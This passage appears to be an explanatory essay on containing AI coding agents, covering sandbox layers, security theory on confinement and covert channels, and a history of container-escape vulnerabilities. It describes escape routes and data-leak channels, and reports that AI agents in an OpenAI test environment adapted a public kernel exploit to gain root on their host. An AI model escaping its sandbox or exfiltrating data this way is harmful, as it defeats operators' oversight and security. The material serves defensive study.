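# Software complexity and the containment of AI agents

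## What an AI agent's sandbox is built from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps by running commands and using other software. Given a bug report, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files, install libraries and run tests with little supervision. The model can make mistakes, and text it reads can mislead it, so security guidance recommends running agents in a sandbox, software that limits which files, machines and accounts the agent can reach.

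A sandbox of this sort usually combines containers, an operating-system kernel, virtual machines, network proxies and a cloud provider's permission system, most of which engineers designed before AI agents existed. The AI company Anthropic calls this approach containment, in which its engineers restrict what an agent can do instead of supervising each action. Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in containment. The discussion below considers whether the number and complexity of the parts make such sandboxes inherently leaky.

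Many agents run without a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from a professional network, a start-up community and university forums, and Prasakis treats the figure as anecdotal.

### Why agents run code at all

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, which is that it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The agent software sends the model a list of messages containing the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

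A coding agent's most useful tool is a shell, the text interface from which a user can start any program on a machine. *Isolation layers*, part of the documentation for a sandbox product from the container software company Docker, explains that coding agents need to execute code, install packages and run tools. An agent has to run tests to find out whether its repair works. The tests need libraries, which are hosted on public servers, and access to private code or a company database requires a password or a key. According to Pirch and colleagues, general-purpose assistants such as the open-source OpenClaw need still more, including the user's account credentials and local files.

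An intruder who wants to break out of a web server's container must first find a way to run code inside it. An agent can already do so, because code execution is "granted by design", as *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The only remaining question is whether the agent can get out. The operator also can't predict what code will run. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, traditional software follows predetermined paths, whereas an agent chooses its actions as it goes, and a web page or file can steer those choices, an attack known as prompt injection. Most agents usually just do routine work such as running tests, but for planning purposes Prasakis therefore assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility.

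### One command, from text to process

Suppose an agent is fixing the checkout page of an online store. It writes one line of shell commands to download a missing library, run the test suite and upload the results to the team's cloud storage.

At this point the command is only text, and the agent software can still refuse it or ask a person. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask, and the sandbox mode determines what its commands can technically do. Approval checks happen before a command starts, so they do little to limit what the test suite does once it is running. The operator must also trust the agent software to apply its own rules. Pirch and colleagues found this trust misplaced in many OpenClaw-style agents, where the model, the tools and the file access all operate with the same privileges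 and some security rules are only written instructions to the model.

Designs differ in where the agent software runs. In the tests by Marchand and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, runs outside the container and passes each command into it. In the set-ups Anthropic documents for Claude Code, the agent program runs inside the boundary with everything it starts, so commands can reach whatever the program holds. OpenAI warns developers of hosted agents that agent-generated code can read the key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service, and has limited that key to making the connection.

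The command next reaches the container runtime, usually a program named runc. The runtime uses the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start the shell as a process with a set of restrictions. During set-up, the runtime usually has the host machine's own privileges, so any error it makes happens outside the container's boundary. Once the shell has started, the runtime is no longer involved and the kernel enforces the restrictions.

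### What makes a container

On Linux, the runtime builds a container from several older mechanisms, since no single feature provides one. Each mechanism covers a different kind of access.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. A program that lists the running processes from inside a container finds only those in that container. Other namespaces do the same for the directory tree, network interfaces, user IDs, host names and the channels processes use to exchange messages. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that the group can use, so that a runaway test cannot use up the machine's resources.

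Many containers run their programs as root, the administrator account. Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and the runtime can grant only some of them. For example, a process may be able to change a file's owner but not set the clock. *BEACON* (2025), a study of container policies, reports that Docker gives a container 14 of 38 capabilities by default.

The remaining mechanism, seccomp, filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or send data. It rejects any call that is not on its list. According to Docker's documentation, the default list leaves out around 44 of more than 300 calls and is "moderately protective" with wide compatibility. The filter can restrict actions that other mechanisms leave open. For instance, namespaces do not separate the date and time, so a container that reset the clock would reset it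 for the whole machine. The filter blocks that call, and the kernel also requires a capability for it. Docker also blocks io_uring, a set of calls for fast input and output, because of vulnerabilities that attackers could use to break out of containers.

All of these are rules that one kernel applies to its own processes. Starting a container does not start another kernel, so containers start quickly and use few resources, but every container on a machine depends on the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is therefore present in all of them.

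In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five sandbox products on one type of server. Inside Daytona, which used runc, they could observe the kernel sharing directly because the system reported exactly the host's kernel version. They also found no system-call filter on any of the 15 threads they examined in Daytona's default installation. The fact that Linux offers a protection and Docker normally turns it on is therefore poor evidence that a particular product uses it.

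Operators can shorten the list of permitted calls. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, describes Confine, a tool that analyses the programs in a container and blocks the calls they never make, more than 145 of them across 150 Docker images. The method suits a database or a web server better than an agent, because an agent with a shell can write and run a program that did not exist when the operator drew up the list.

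### A second kernel

A virtual machine puts the boundary lower down. Using processor features, a hypervisor gives the guest its own region of memory and a set of simulated devices, and a complete kernel runs on top of them. When the shop's test suite opens a file, the guest kernel handles the request. The host kernel handles only the hypervisor's requests on the guest's behalf, such as reading a block from the file that serves as the guest's disk.

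Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same small and large workloads in each product and counted the distinct system calls that reached the host. Firecracker, which runs stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs, made 13 distinct calls under both workloads, while the runc container made 57 under the small workload and 62 under the large one. Hostile code might try calls that ordinary workloads don't use, so the number of calls a product allows also matters. Firecracker's own filter permits at most 55 distinct calls.

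A microVM still requires trust in the hypervisor, the code for the simulated devices and the processor, along with the part of the host kernel that they use. Prasakis ranks microVMs above containers but adds that security depends on the implementation as well as the theoretical guarantees.

Operators can also nest the two techniques. Cloud customers commonly run containers inside a virtual machine, and Docker's product for agents gives each agent a microVM with a container engine inside it. The arrangement determines how many agents a failure exposes. If twenty agents' containers share one virtual machine, an agent that exploits a flaw in the machine's kernel can reach the other nineteen, but the hypervisor still protects the provider's other customers.

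### Orchestrator, network and identity

On a laptop, the command has now reached the hardware. A company that runs thousands of agents adds an orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, to spread containers over many machines. The basic unit in Kubernetes is the pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. *Container-based Cluster Orchestration Systems* (2018) describes how Kubernetes passes the work of running containers through a standard interface to a program such as containerd or CRI-O, which can in turn use runc.

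The orchestrator stores and distributes the settings that the runtimes use to build containers, but it does not separate processes itself. Its central server checks who may request what. That server, the program on each machine that carries out its instructions, and the database that holds the settings must therefore all work correctly. Even if every component does, an account with permission to start any container with any settings could start one with no restrictions.

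The first part of the agent's command downloads a library over the network. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between sandbox and host from the boundary between sandbox and network. Limits on egress, or outbound traffic, protect the data the operator has placed in the sandbox and protect outsiders from the agent, and even the strongest virtual machine provides neither protection.

Sandbox products differ in whether they give agents internet access by default. E2B's hosted sandboxes can reach the open internet unless the customer adds rules to limit access. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex goes online during set-up to install the specified dependencies, then removes any secrets and, by default, runs the agent offline. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware as the risks of allowing access.

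A package proxy is a compromise between the two. It is an internal server that fetches libraries from public collections for the agent, which can then install what it needs during a task without any other connection. A firewall blocks every other destination. The operator must trust the proxy's software, which is exposed to both the agent and the internet, and the strangers who wrote the packages.

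The last part of the command, the upload, depends on identity and access management (IAM), the cloud rules that set what each identity may do. The provider's servers check the credential sent with the request and look up what it allows. The container and the virtual machine do not affect that decision. If the rules let the identity read every file the company stores, the agent can read them too, even if the sandbox has no flaws.

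VentureBeat reports that most production deployments keep authentication tokens with the agent. Some newer designs keep them outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* puts only a placeholder in the virtual machine, and a proxy on the host substitutes the real credential for exact, pre-approved destinations. OpenAI recommends a similar broker. This prevents code in the sandbox from copying the credential, but the agent can still use it to send a harmful request to an approved destination.

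### Three ways out

The layers can fail to contain an agent in three ways, and each needs a different repair. An office building can illustrate all three.

A boundary flaw is a defect in the code of an isolation mechanism, such as a kernel bug that a program can trigger through a permitted system call. It can exist even if the sandbox's operators have made no mistake, and the remedy is a patch from the mechanism's developers.

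A misconfiguration is a setup error that keeps a sound isolation mechanism from isolating. For example, someone might start a container with all of root's capabilities, or attach a host folder that it doesn't need. A patch won't help, because the software is doing what its settings specify.

A permitted channel is a connection or credential that the operator gave the agent on purpose and that the agent can misuse. For example, an agent that is allowed to upload test results to cloud storage can upload other data to the same place.

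Real cases can fit partly into each of the last two. For example, when a token has wider rights than the task requires, the operator meant to supply the token but probably not the extra rights. The sensible test is what the operator intended, which outsiders often have to infer.

### The size of the stack

Lines of code are a crude measure of complexity, though *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on software failures, cites the view that no available measure predicts error rates better. By that measure, most of a sandbox's complexity is in the kernel. A test version of Linux 7.2 from June 2026 had 43.2 million lines across all files, about 32.4 million of them code, according to sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The total had passed 20 million in mid-2015 and 40 million in January 2025, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*.

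The kernel's total line count overstates how much code an agent can attack. More than half of the kernel consists of drivers, many of which load only when the matching hardware is present. The code for AMD graphics chips alone is about 6.35 million lines, and a server without such a chip does not need to load it. A better measure is the amount of code behind the roughly 300 system calls, minus whatever the filter removes, but this cannot be determined from the total line count.

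Kubernetes is smaller but still large. Factory's *Kubernetes*, a machine-generated guide to the source, counts about 3.57 million lines of Go code, including tests but excluding code copied from other projects. Webster (2019), reporting on a security audit in *Captain, we've detected a disturbance in space-time. It's coming from Earth*, gave about two million, although the two counts may not cover the same files. Neither total includes the hypervisor, the proxies or the cloud provider's permission system.

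Code size should affect boundary flaws most directly, since more reachable code offers more places for a defect. It can also lead to misconfiguration. The 2019 auditors, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Kubernetes Security Audits Published*, found Kubernetes hard to configure and deploy, with some components having "confusing default settings". Permitted channels, however, would exist even in a flawless hundred-line sandbox if the agent had to fetch libraries and upload results. Whether agent sandboxes are inherently leaky therefore depends on how much of the leakage comes from complexity, how much from poor set-up that better defaults could fix, and how much from access that a useful agent needs.

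## What security theory says about complexity and confinement

The advice to keep security mechanisms small goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, it had mostly protected a computer by keeping outsiders away and clearing every user for the most secret data on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a threat that this arrangement did not cover, a "malicious user" with a legitimate account who can write and run programs. An AI agent with a shell has much the same access as this user.

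### A checkpoint small enough to check

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, an idealised checkpoint between programs and everything they might use. Whenever a program tries to read a file, start another program or use a device, the monitor checks a table of permissions to see whether the program's user is allowed that kind of access. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions in the cells.

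Anderson set three requirements for any hardware and software that implements this idea. Programs must be unable to tamper with it. The system must invoke it on every access. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system to show how real systems fell short. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write data, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the machine did not check every access. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the checkpoint, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied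 to every system then on sale.

The Linux kernel is even larger, with more than a hundred lines of code for every instruction in GCOS III. A server loads only part of that code, but all the code it loads runs with full privileges, so a flaw in one part can undo the checks in another. By Anderson's standard, nobody could certify a sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel for isolation.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a system that fails the three requirements only lacks a guarantee of security. It might contain many flaws that an agent could use, or none. Testing does not settle the matter either. Anderson pointed out that if a "tiger team" of specialists tries to break into a system and fails, the system's security is still unknown. The point was hypothetical, since every known team had succeeded.

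Even a certified reference monitor would have limits. Anderson's design assumed that the hardware worked, that the system had identified its users correctly and that other measures protected the communication lines. The monitor also enforced only the permissions it was given, so a perfect one would still not stop an agent from misusing a permitted channel.

Anderson proposed building such a system around a "security kernel", a small core that would hold all the access checks. Developers could place it inside a new operating system that everyone shared, or inside a control program that gave each user a separate virtual machine, much as hypervisors do today. A modern descendant is seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness.

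### Fewer parts and fewer privileges

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave designers eight principles. One of them, economy of mechanism, is to keep a design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that a flaw allowing forbidden access causes no trouble in normal use, because normal users don't attempt such access. Developers therefore have to inspect the code line by line, which is feasible only if there isn't much of it.

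Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves auditors fewer privileged programs to examine. In the online store example, an agent that can write to one storage folder fits the principle, while one that can read every file the company owns does not. Least privilege also reduces the harm from a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

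Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is that designers should minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, since every shared part is a possible path for information between users. Containers that share a kernel follow this principle less well than separate virtual machines do.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings about where a design needs another look, rather than as absolute rules. They also explained why security is so hard to measure. The work needed to guess a four-letter password is easy to calculate, because there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. But to defeat a protection mechanism, an attacker usually has to find a mistake in its implementation, and they thought it was very difficult to estimate reliably how long that would take. Designers can therefore use theory to learn what a guarantee requires, but not to measure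 how secure a particular sandbox is without one.

### Leaks through a boundary that holds

A small, correct mechanism can still leak information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs another person's program on private data. Suppose the program calculates the customer's tax. The operating system can stop it from reading anything except the tax records. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing those records to the program's owner. An operator who gives an AI agent private code to work on faces the same problem.

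Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Others use things that hardly anyone would think of as storage. For example, many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. One program can then send ones and zeros by opening and closing a file while another checks whether the file is in use. A program with permission only to read files could leak data this way.

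Lampson also pointed to "legitimate channels", outputs that the arrangement requires. For instance, the program's owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the amounts on it can encode data. A strict format for bills might reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take more drastic measures. The upload of test results in the online store is also a legitimate channel, and it can carry far more data than a bill.

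A covert channel is a route that nobody intended for communication at all. For example, a program can vary how much it calculates and uses the disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the effect on speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson noted that information theory provides codes that will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

Total isolation would prevent all of this by forbidding a confined program to call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson called this impractical and proposed a looser rule, under which a confined program may call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system has to be trusted, so its designers must list every channel it offers and block each one. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of "even moderate complexity".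 The customer could fix the values for bills and system load in advance, and the operating system could enforce them, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where that was too burdensome, the customer could accept a cap on the rate of leakage.

Complexity can weaken confinement even without bugs, because each shared component may be another covert channel that the designers have to find. But Lampson's standard is stricter than most operators of agents need. A covert channel works only if a receiver outside is watching for the signal, and it does not let an agent delete a database or take over another machine. An agent with network access and a credential can usually send much more data through legitimate channels.

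### When extra parts help

Whether an additional part makes a sandbox worse depends on how the parts fit together. A simple calculation with invented probabilities illustrates this.

Suppose that containment depends on thirty components, all of which must hold, and that each independently has a 99% chance of holding for a year. The chance that all thirty hold is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Containment would therefore fail in roughly one year out of four, even though each component is reliable on its own.

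Suppose instead that the agent has to get through two boundaries, a container and the virtual machine around it, and that each fails 10% of the time, ten times as often as each component in the previous case. If the failures are independent, both boundaries fail together only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

The boundaries may not fail independently. Suppose one management server configures both, and 5% of the time it fails in a way that opens both. The sandbox then holds only if the server and at least one boundary hold, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The failure rate rises from 1% to about 6%, nearly all of it due to the server. Adding a third boundary of the same quality would lower the rate only to about 5.1%, while halving the server's failure rate would lower it to about 3.5%.

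The risk of an escape can also grow with the number of runs. If each run of an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in an escape, the chance of at least one escape in 100,000 independent runs is about 63%. Real runs are not independent, so this calculation can overstate or understate the risk. A million runs will produce no escapes if the sandbox has no flaw the agent can find, but if the agent finds one in a single run, it may be able to use it in every later run.

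The number of components alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a system contains an agent. A component improves containment if the agent must defeat it in addition to the others, and weakens containment if the agent can use it to bypass them. A microVM around a container is mainly a barrier, while an orchestrator is mainly a shared dependency. A package proxy gives the agent one more program to attack, but it may still be safer than an open internet connection.

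### Does more code mean more vulnerabilities?

Nobody has measured those probabilities in real systems. Related research has found that larger and more complicated code tends to contain more known vulnerabilities, but the relationship is loose.

*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) studied Windows Vista, an operating system of more than 40 million lines of code. It compared the size, complexity and editing history of Vista's program files with the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed after release. The number of vulnerabilities in a file had a correlation of 0.28 with its lines of code and 0.29 with its number of edits, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Predictions that combined all the measures typically identified about one in five of the vulnerable files.

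*On the Relationship between Software Complexity and Security* (2020), a review, cites a study of 52 releases of the Firefox browser that also found a positive correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities. The review calls complexity the main reason for vulnerabilities, which is a stronger claim than the figures from Vista support.

In 2011, Shin, Meneely and colleagues examined Firefox and a version of the Linux kernel in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*. The kernel had over three million lines and 258 known vulnerabilities. In both projects, at least 24 of the 28 measures differed between vulnerable files and the rest in the expected direction. The measures were much less impressive as a way to find vulnerable files. Fewer than 1.4% of files were vulnerable, and over 95% of the files that the prediction models flagged were false alarms. For the kernel,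 a model based on complexity would have reduced the number of lines to inspect by only 7% compared with choosing files at random. Models based on how often the code had changed, or on who had changed it, would have reduced it by more than 28%.

The poor result for complexity is less damaging to the classic argument than it looks. Complex files tend to be long, so they take longer to inspect. If flaws were spread fairly evenly through the code, a model that selected long files would find more flaws per file but hardly any more per line. Size would then help little in locating flaws, but deleting code would still remove them.

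Newer and broader data also show that simple code measures are related to vulnerabilities but predict them weakly. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) used 224,533 functions from 755 open-source projects; 6,062 of the functions contained vulnerabilities. A classifier given only 23 simple measures of each function scored 20 out of 100 on a scale that combines missed flaws and false alarms, compared with 4 for random guessing. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the classifier's score.

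*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) tests whether deleting code removes flaws, using two smaller versions of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. Two groups copied OpenSSL's 269,000 lines after a severe flaw called Heartbleed was discovered in it in April 2014. Developers from the OpenBSD project removed 22% of the code to make LibreSSL, and Google removed 70% to make BoringSSL. The original code contained 59 other vulnerabilities that were discovered only after the new libraries appeared. Blessing and colleagues traced each one and found that 15 (25%) were gone from LibreSSL and 24 (41%) from BoringSSL.

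Removing code reduced vulnerabilities, but in BoringSSL the reduction was far from proportional. The 30% of the code that Google kept contained 59% of the flaws, about twice the original density. Google kept what its browser and phones needed, and heavily used code may have more flaws or may simply get more scrutiny. The designer of a minimal sandbox could face the same problem, since the functions an agent needs have to stay.

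Vulnerability density also varies between projects. In versions from about 2010 to 2015, Blessing and colleagues counted 1.19 catalogued vulnerabilities for every thousand lines added to OpenSSL, 0.40 for Ubuntu Linux and 0.29 for Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. They also report a correlation of 0.8 between the number of lines added in each OpenSSL version and the number of vulnerabilities it introduced. However, that correlation is based on only four versions, and the rank correlation calculated from their published figures is 0.4.

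All these studies count only flaws that someone has found and reported, so their counts can be badly misleading. Between 2010 and 2020, the public CVE catalogue listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Yet LibreSSL had inherited 44 of the 59 flaws in the experiment, and BoringSSL had inherited 35. A component with few entries may be well built, or its developers may not have filed entries for its flaws.

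### Early guidelines for containing AI

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy applied these ideas to AI in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), when agents that could operate a computer were still largely hypothetical. They considered laboratory tests of a system with human-level or greater abilities that might try to escape. They identified seven problems to solve, from deciding what the AI might be capable of to ensuring that one failure did not make the whole containment system fail.

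The guidelines sort containment by how much inconvenience it imposes. Heavy containment is meant to withstand a superintelligence, for example by restricting its output to a few yes-or-no answers. Medium containment, such as specialised hardware, imposes burdens that a responsible laboratory might accept even in a competitive field. Light containment, such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, is what researchers will tolerate when they don't expect trouble. Most sandboxes for today's coding agents would fall into the light category, which the guidelines describe as unlikely to suffice against a superintelligence.

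Babcock and colleagues asked developers to build containers from existing tools of different kinds, because tools of the same kind tend to share weaknesses. For example, a restricted programming language, a system-call filter and a virtual machine would work better together than two virtual machines. The AI should be able to attack an outer layer only after breaking every layer inside it, and detectors should raise the alarm when a layer breaks. The two boundaries in the arithmetic above follow the same reasoning, and a shared dependency would weaken them in the same way.

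They also recommended checking a component's complexity and past vulnerabilities before exposing it to an AI. When they searched the CVE catalogue, they found critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked. Drivers for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, worried them in particular because these drivers have a complicated attack surface and low-level access to the hardware. They suggested filtering the calls that reach the driver but were unsure how best to deal with the risk.

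Their assumptions about the network fit current agents less well. They expected the AI to run on a cluster of machines with no internet connection, but the agent in the online store has to download a library and upload its results. They were more prescient in warning that a researcher who ran into the limits of an awkward container might break something essential to get round them. They saw containment as a tool for developing and testing AI systems that would eventually be safe without it, not as a long-term solution.

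## Container escapes in the vulnerability record, 2014 to 2026

The closest public evidence of how often container boundaries fail is the record of flaws that researchers and attackers have found since 2014 in containers and the software around them. Most of these flaws have an entry in the CVE catalogue and a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 or more is high and 9 or more is critical. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

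### The shared kernel

An escape through the kernel often begins with an ordinary privilege-escalation flaw, which lets a low-privileged user become root. An attacker who controls the kernel can then remove the container's restrictions.

Linux lets many programs share one copy of a file in memory. When a program with read-only access tries to change the file, the kernel should give it a private copy. Dirty COW was a timing error in this step that let the change reach the shared copy. It entered Linux in 2007, and attackers were already using it when the maintainers fixed it in October 2016. Dirty Pipe, fixed in early 2022, was a mistake in different code that also let a program overwrite the shared copy. To exploit either flaw, an attacker only needed to be able to run code and read a file. CISA lists both as exploited.

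The same kind of flaw appeared again in 2026 with Fragnesia, an error in network code that decrypts data without first copying it. The kernel could lose track that some of the data belonged to a file's shared copy and overwrite it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46300* (2026) reports that an exploit is public. Another privilege escalation flaw from that spring, Copy Fail, had been in Linux for nine years. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added it to the catalogue the same week its discoverers published their write-up.

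Attackers can also use a flaw long after it is fixed. In CVE-2022-0492, the kernel did not properly check who could use a feature of cgroups that runs a program on the host. The maintainers fixed it in early 2022, but CISA added it to the catalogue only on June 2, 2026, according to the security company Field Effect. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warns in its alert *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* that attackers are exploiting unpatched systems that use version 1 of cgroups. Linux distributors often copy fixes into older kernel versions, so the version number doesn't reliably show whether a system is safe. Field Effect advises checking for the distributor's patch instead.

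CVE-2026-53362 is a missing size check in the Linux kernel code that splits network packets into fragments. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), a user inside a container could exploit it to bypass SELinux's extra access rules and become root on the host. Red Hat released a fixed kernel on July 2. On July 19, AI agents in a test environment at OpenAI noticed that their machine's kernel had the flaw. They downloaded the public exploit, adapted it and gained root on the host, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. CISA listed the flaw in late August. SecurityWeek was not aware of any other reported exploitation when it published *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, so AI agents may be the only known attackers to have used it.

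Researchers disclosed several more kernel flaws in 2026. SCTPhantom, which had been in the kernel for 18 years, also allowed container escapes (Antipov 2026, *18 лет в ядре Linux*). GhostLock let any logged-in user gain root and escape a container (Krčmář, *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota*). UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists three more, Dirty Decrypt, PinTheft and CIFSwitch, along with a hypervisor flaw.

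A public exploit for CVE-2026-80521, a memory error in the code that local programs use to exchange messages, came out before some users could get the fix. The kernel's developers fixed the error on August 6, and a security firm published a working exploit on September 22. A day later, Ubuntu still listed the main kernels of two of its long-term versions as vulnerable, according to *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026). A process in a standard container could reach the faulty code through ordinary operations. Whittaker found no confirmed attacks, and CISA had not listed the flaw.

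### The container runtime

A runtime is most exposed during set-up, when it uses the host's privileges on files that a stranger may have supplied.

The first well-known Docker breakout, in June 2014, came from a badly designed default. Docker removed a list of dangerous capabilities from root inside a container and left the rest. The list omitted a capability that bypasses permission checks on reading files, and a researcher used it to read files on the host. Docker 0.12 instead removed every capability and restored only the few that containers needed.

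CVE-2019-5736 was a flaw in how the container runtime runc handled a reference to its own program file. Malicious code in a container could overwrite the host's copy of runc, and the host would then run the attacker's code the next time it started a container. CVE-2022-0811 affected CRI-O, one of the programs that run containers for Kubernetes. Kubernetes lets users change a few kernel settings designated as safe. CRI-O passed these settings to a helper program that parsed the text differently, so a user who could create a pod could include a forbidden setting.

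In January 2024 the security company Snyk disclosed four flaws under the name Leaky Vessels. One was in runc, which could leave a host directory open to a new container. The other three were in BuildKit, which Docker uses to build images, the packaged files from which containers start. A malicious image or build file could read or delete files on the host, or run with privileges the user had not approved.

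The three runc flaws of November 2025 have the best public documentation of any in this history. Sarai (2025) announced them on behalf of runc's maintainers in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. All three could lead to a full escape. Linux presents some of the kernel's controls as files, and runc hides or protects the dangerous ones. In two of the flaws, an attacker could swap a file while runc was setting up the container, which caused runc to make one of those controls writable. In the third, the attacker could redirect what runc was writing.

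The advisory gives each flaw 7.3, in the high range, while OODA Loop's *Runc Vulnerabilities Can Be Exploited to Escape Containers* reports a medium rating. Sarai explains that ratings might differ partly because the 7.3 applies to runc itself, where the attacker is a local user. Sarai expected a much higher score for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes. OODA Loop reported no active exploitation at the time.

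### Orchestrators and add-ons

Some flaws let an attacker get past a container's boundary without breaking the container. One, CVE-2020-8558, was in the Kubernetes program that directs network traffic on each machine. Many programs accept connections only on an internal address that other machines cannot normally reach, and some skip password checks for that reason. Kubernetes changed a network setting on the host, which made those addresses reachable from neighbouring machines and some containers. The Kubernetes maintainers rated the flaw's severity 5.4 for a typical cluster but 8.8 for one where the central server still had an old unauthenticated port open.

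The worst of the ingress-nginx flaws, CVE-2025-1974, also came from misplaced trust in an internal network. Ingress-nginx is an add-on that routes web traffic from outside the cluster to the right pod. The part that checked proposed settings accepted requests from anything on the cluster's internal network without requiring credentials. An attacker in any pod might therefore run code in the add-on, which by default could read every secret stored in the cluster.

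The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors. In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw that let a malicious image gain access to the host's files by changing a file after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another in February 2025. In July 2025 it fixed a different flaw, which let settings inside an image influence a program that the toolkit ran with the host's privileges.

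The table sorts the main cases by layer.

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | What the attacker already needed | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kernel** | | | | |
| Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) | A program cannot change a file it may only read | Ability to run code | 7.0 or 7.8, depending on the source | October 2016 |
| Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) | The same | Ability to run code | 7.8 | Early 2022 |
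| CVE-2022-0492 | Only the host's administrator can set a program to run on the host | Weakly restricted container, cgroups version 1 | 7.8 | Early 2022 |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | An ordinary user cannot become root | Ordinary user account | 7.8 | Linux 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | A program cannot change a file it may only read | Ordinary user account | 7.8 | May 2026 |
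| CVE-2026-53362 | Network data fits in the memory set aside for it | Ability to create network namespaces | "Important" (Red Hat) | July 2026 |
| SCTPhantom (CVE-2026-64564) | An ordinary user cannot become root | Local access | 8.5 | 2026 |
| **Runtime** | | | | |
| Docker breakout, 2014 | A list of dangerous capabilities is complete | Root in a container | None | Docker 0.12 |
| CVE-2019-5736 | A container cannot reach the host's copy of runc | Root in a container | 8.6 | February 2019 |
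| CVE-2022-0811 | Two programs read the same setting in the same way | Permission to create a pod | 8.8 | March 2022 |
| Leaky Vessels (four CVEs) | Set-up and build steps leave nothing of the host exposed | Malicious image or build file | 8.6 to 10 | runc 1.1.12, BuildKit 0.12.5 |
| runc, 2025 (three CVEs) | Files stay the same while runc uses them | Control over how a container mounts files | 7.3 each | runc 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 |
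| **Orchestrator and add-ons** | | | | |
| CVE-2020-8558 | Other machines cannot reach internal addresses | Access to the local network, or a container on the machine | 5.4 or 8.8 | Mid-2020 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (three CVEs) | An image cannot influence a privileged set-up step | Malicious image | 8.3 to 9.0 | Versions 1.16.2, 1.17.4 and 1.17.8 |
| ingress-nginx (CVE-2025-1974) | Everything on the internal network is trustworthy | Access to the pod network | 9.8 | March 2025 |

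### The same mistakes again

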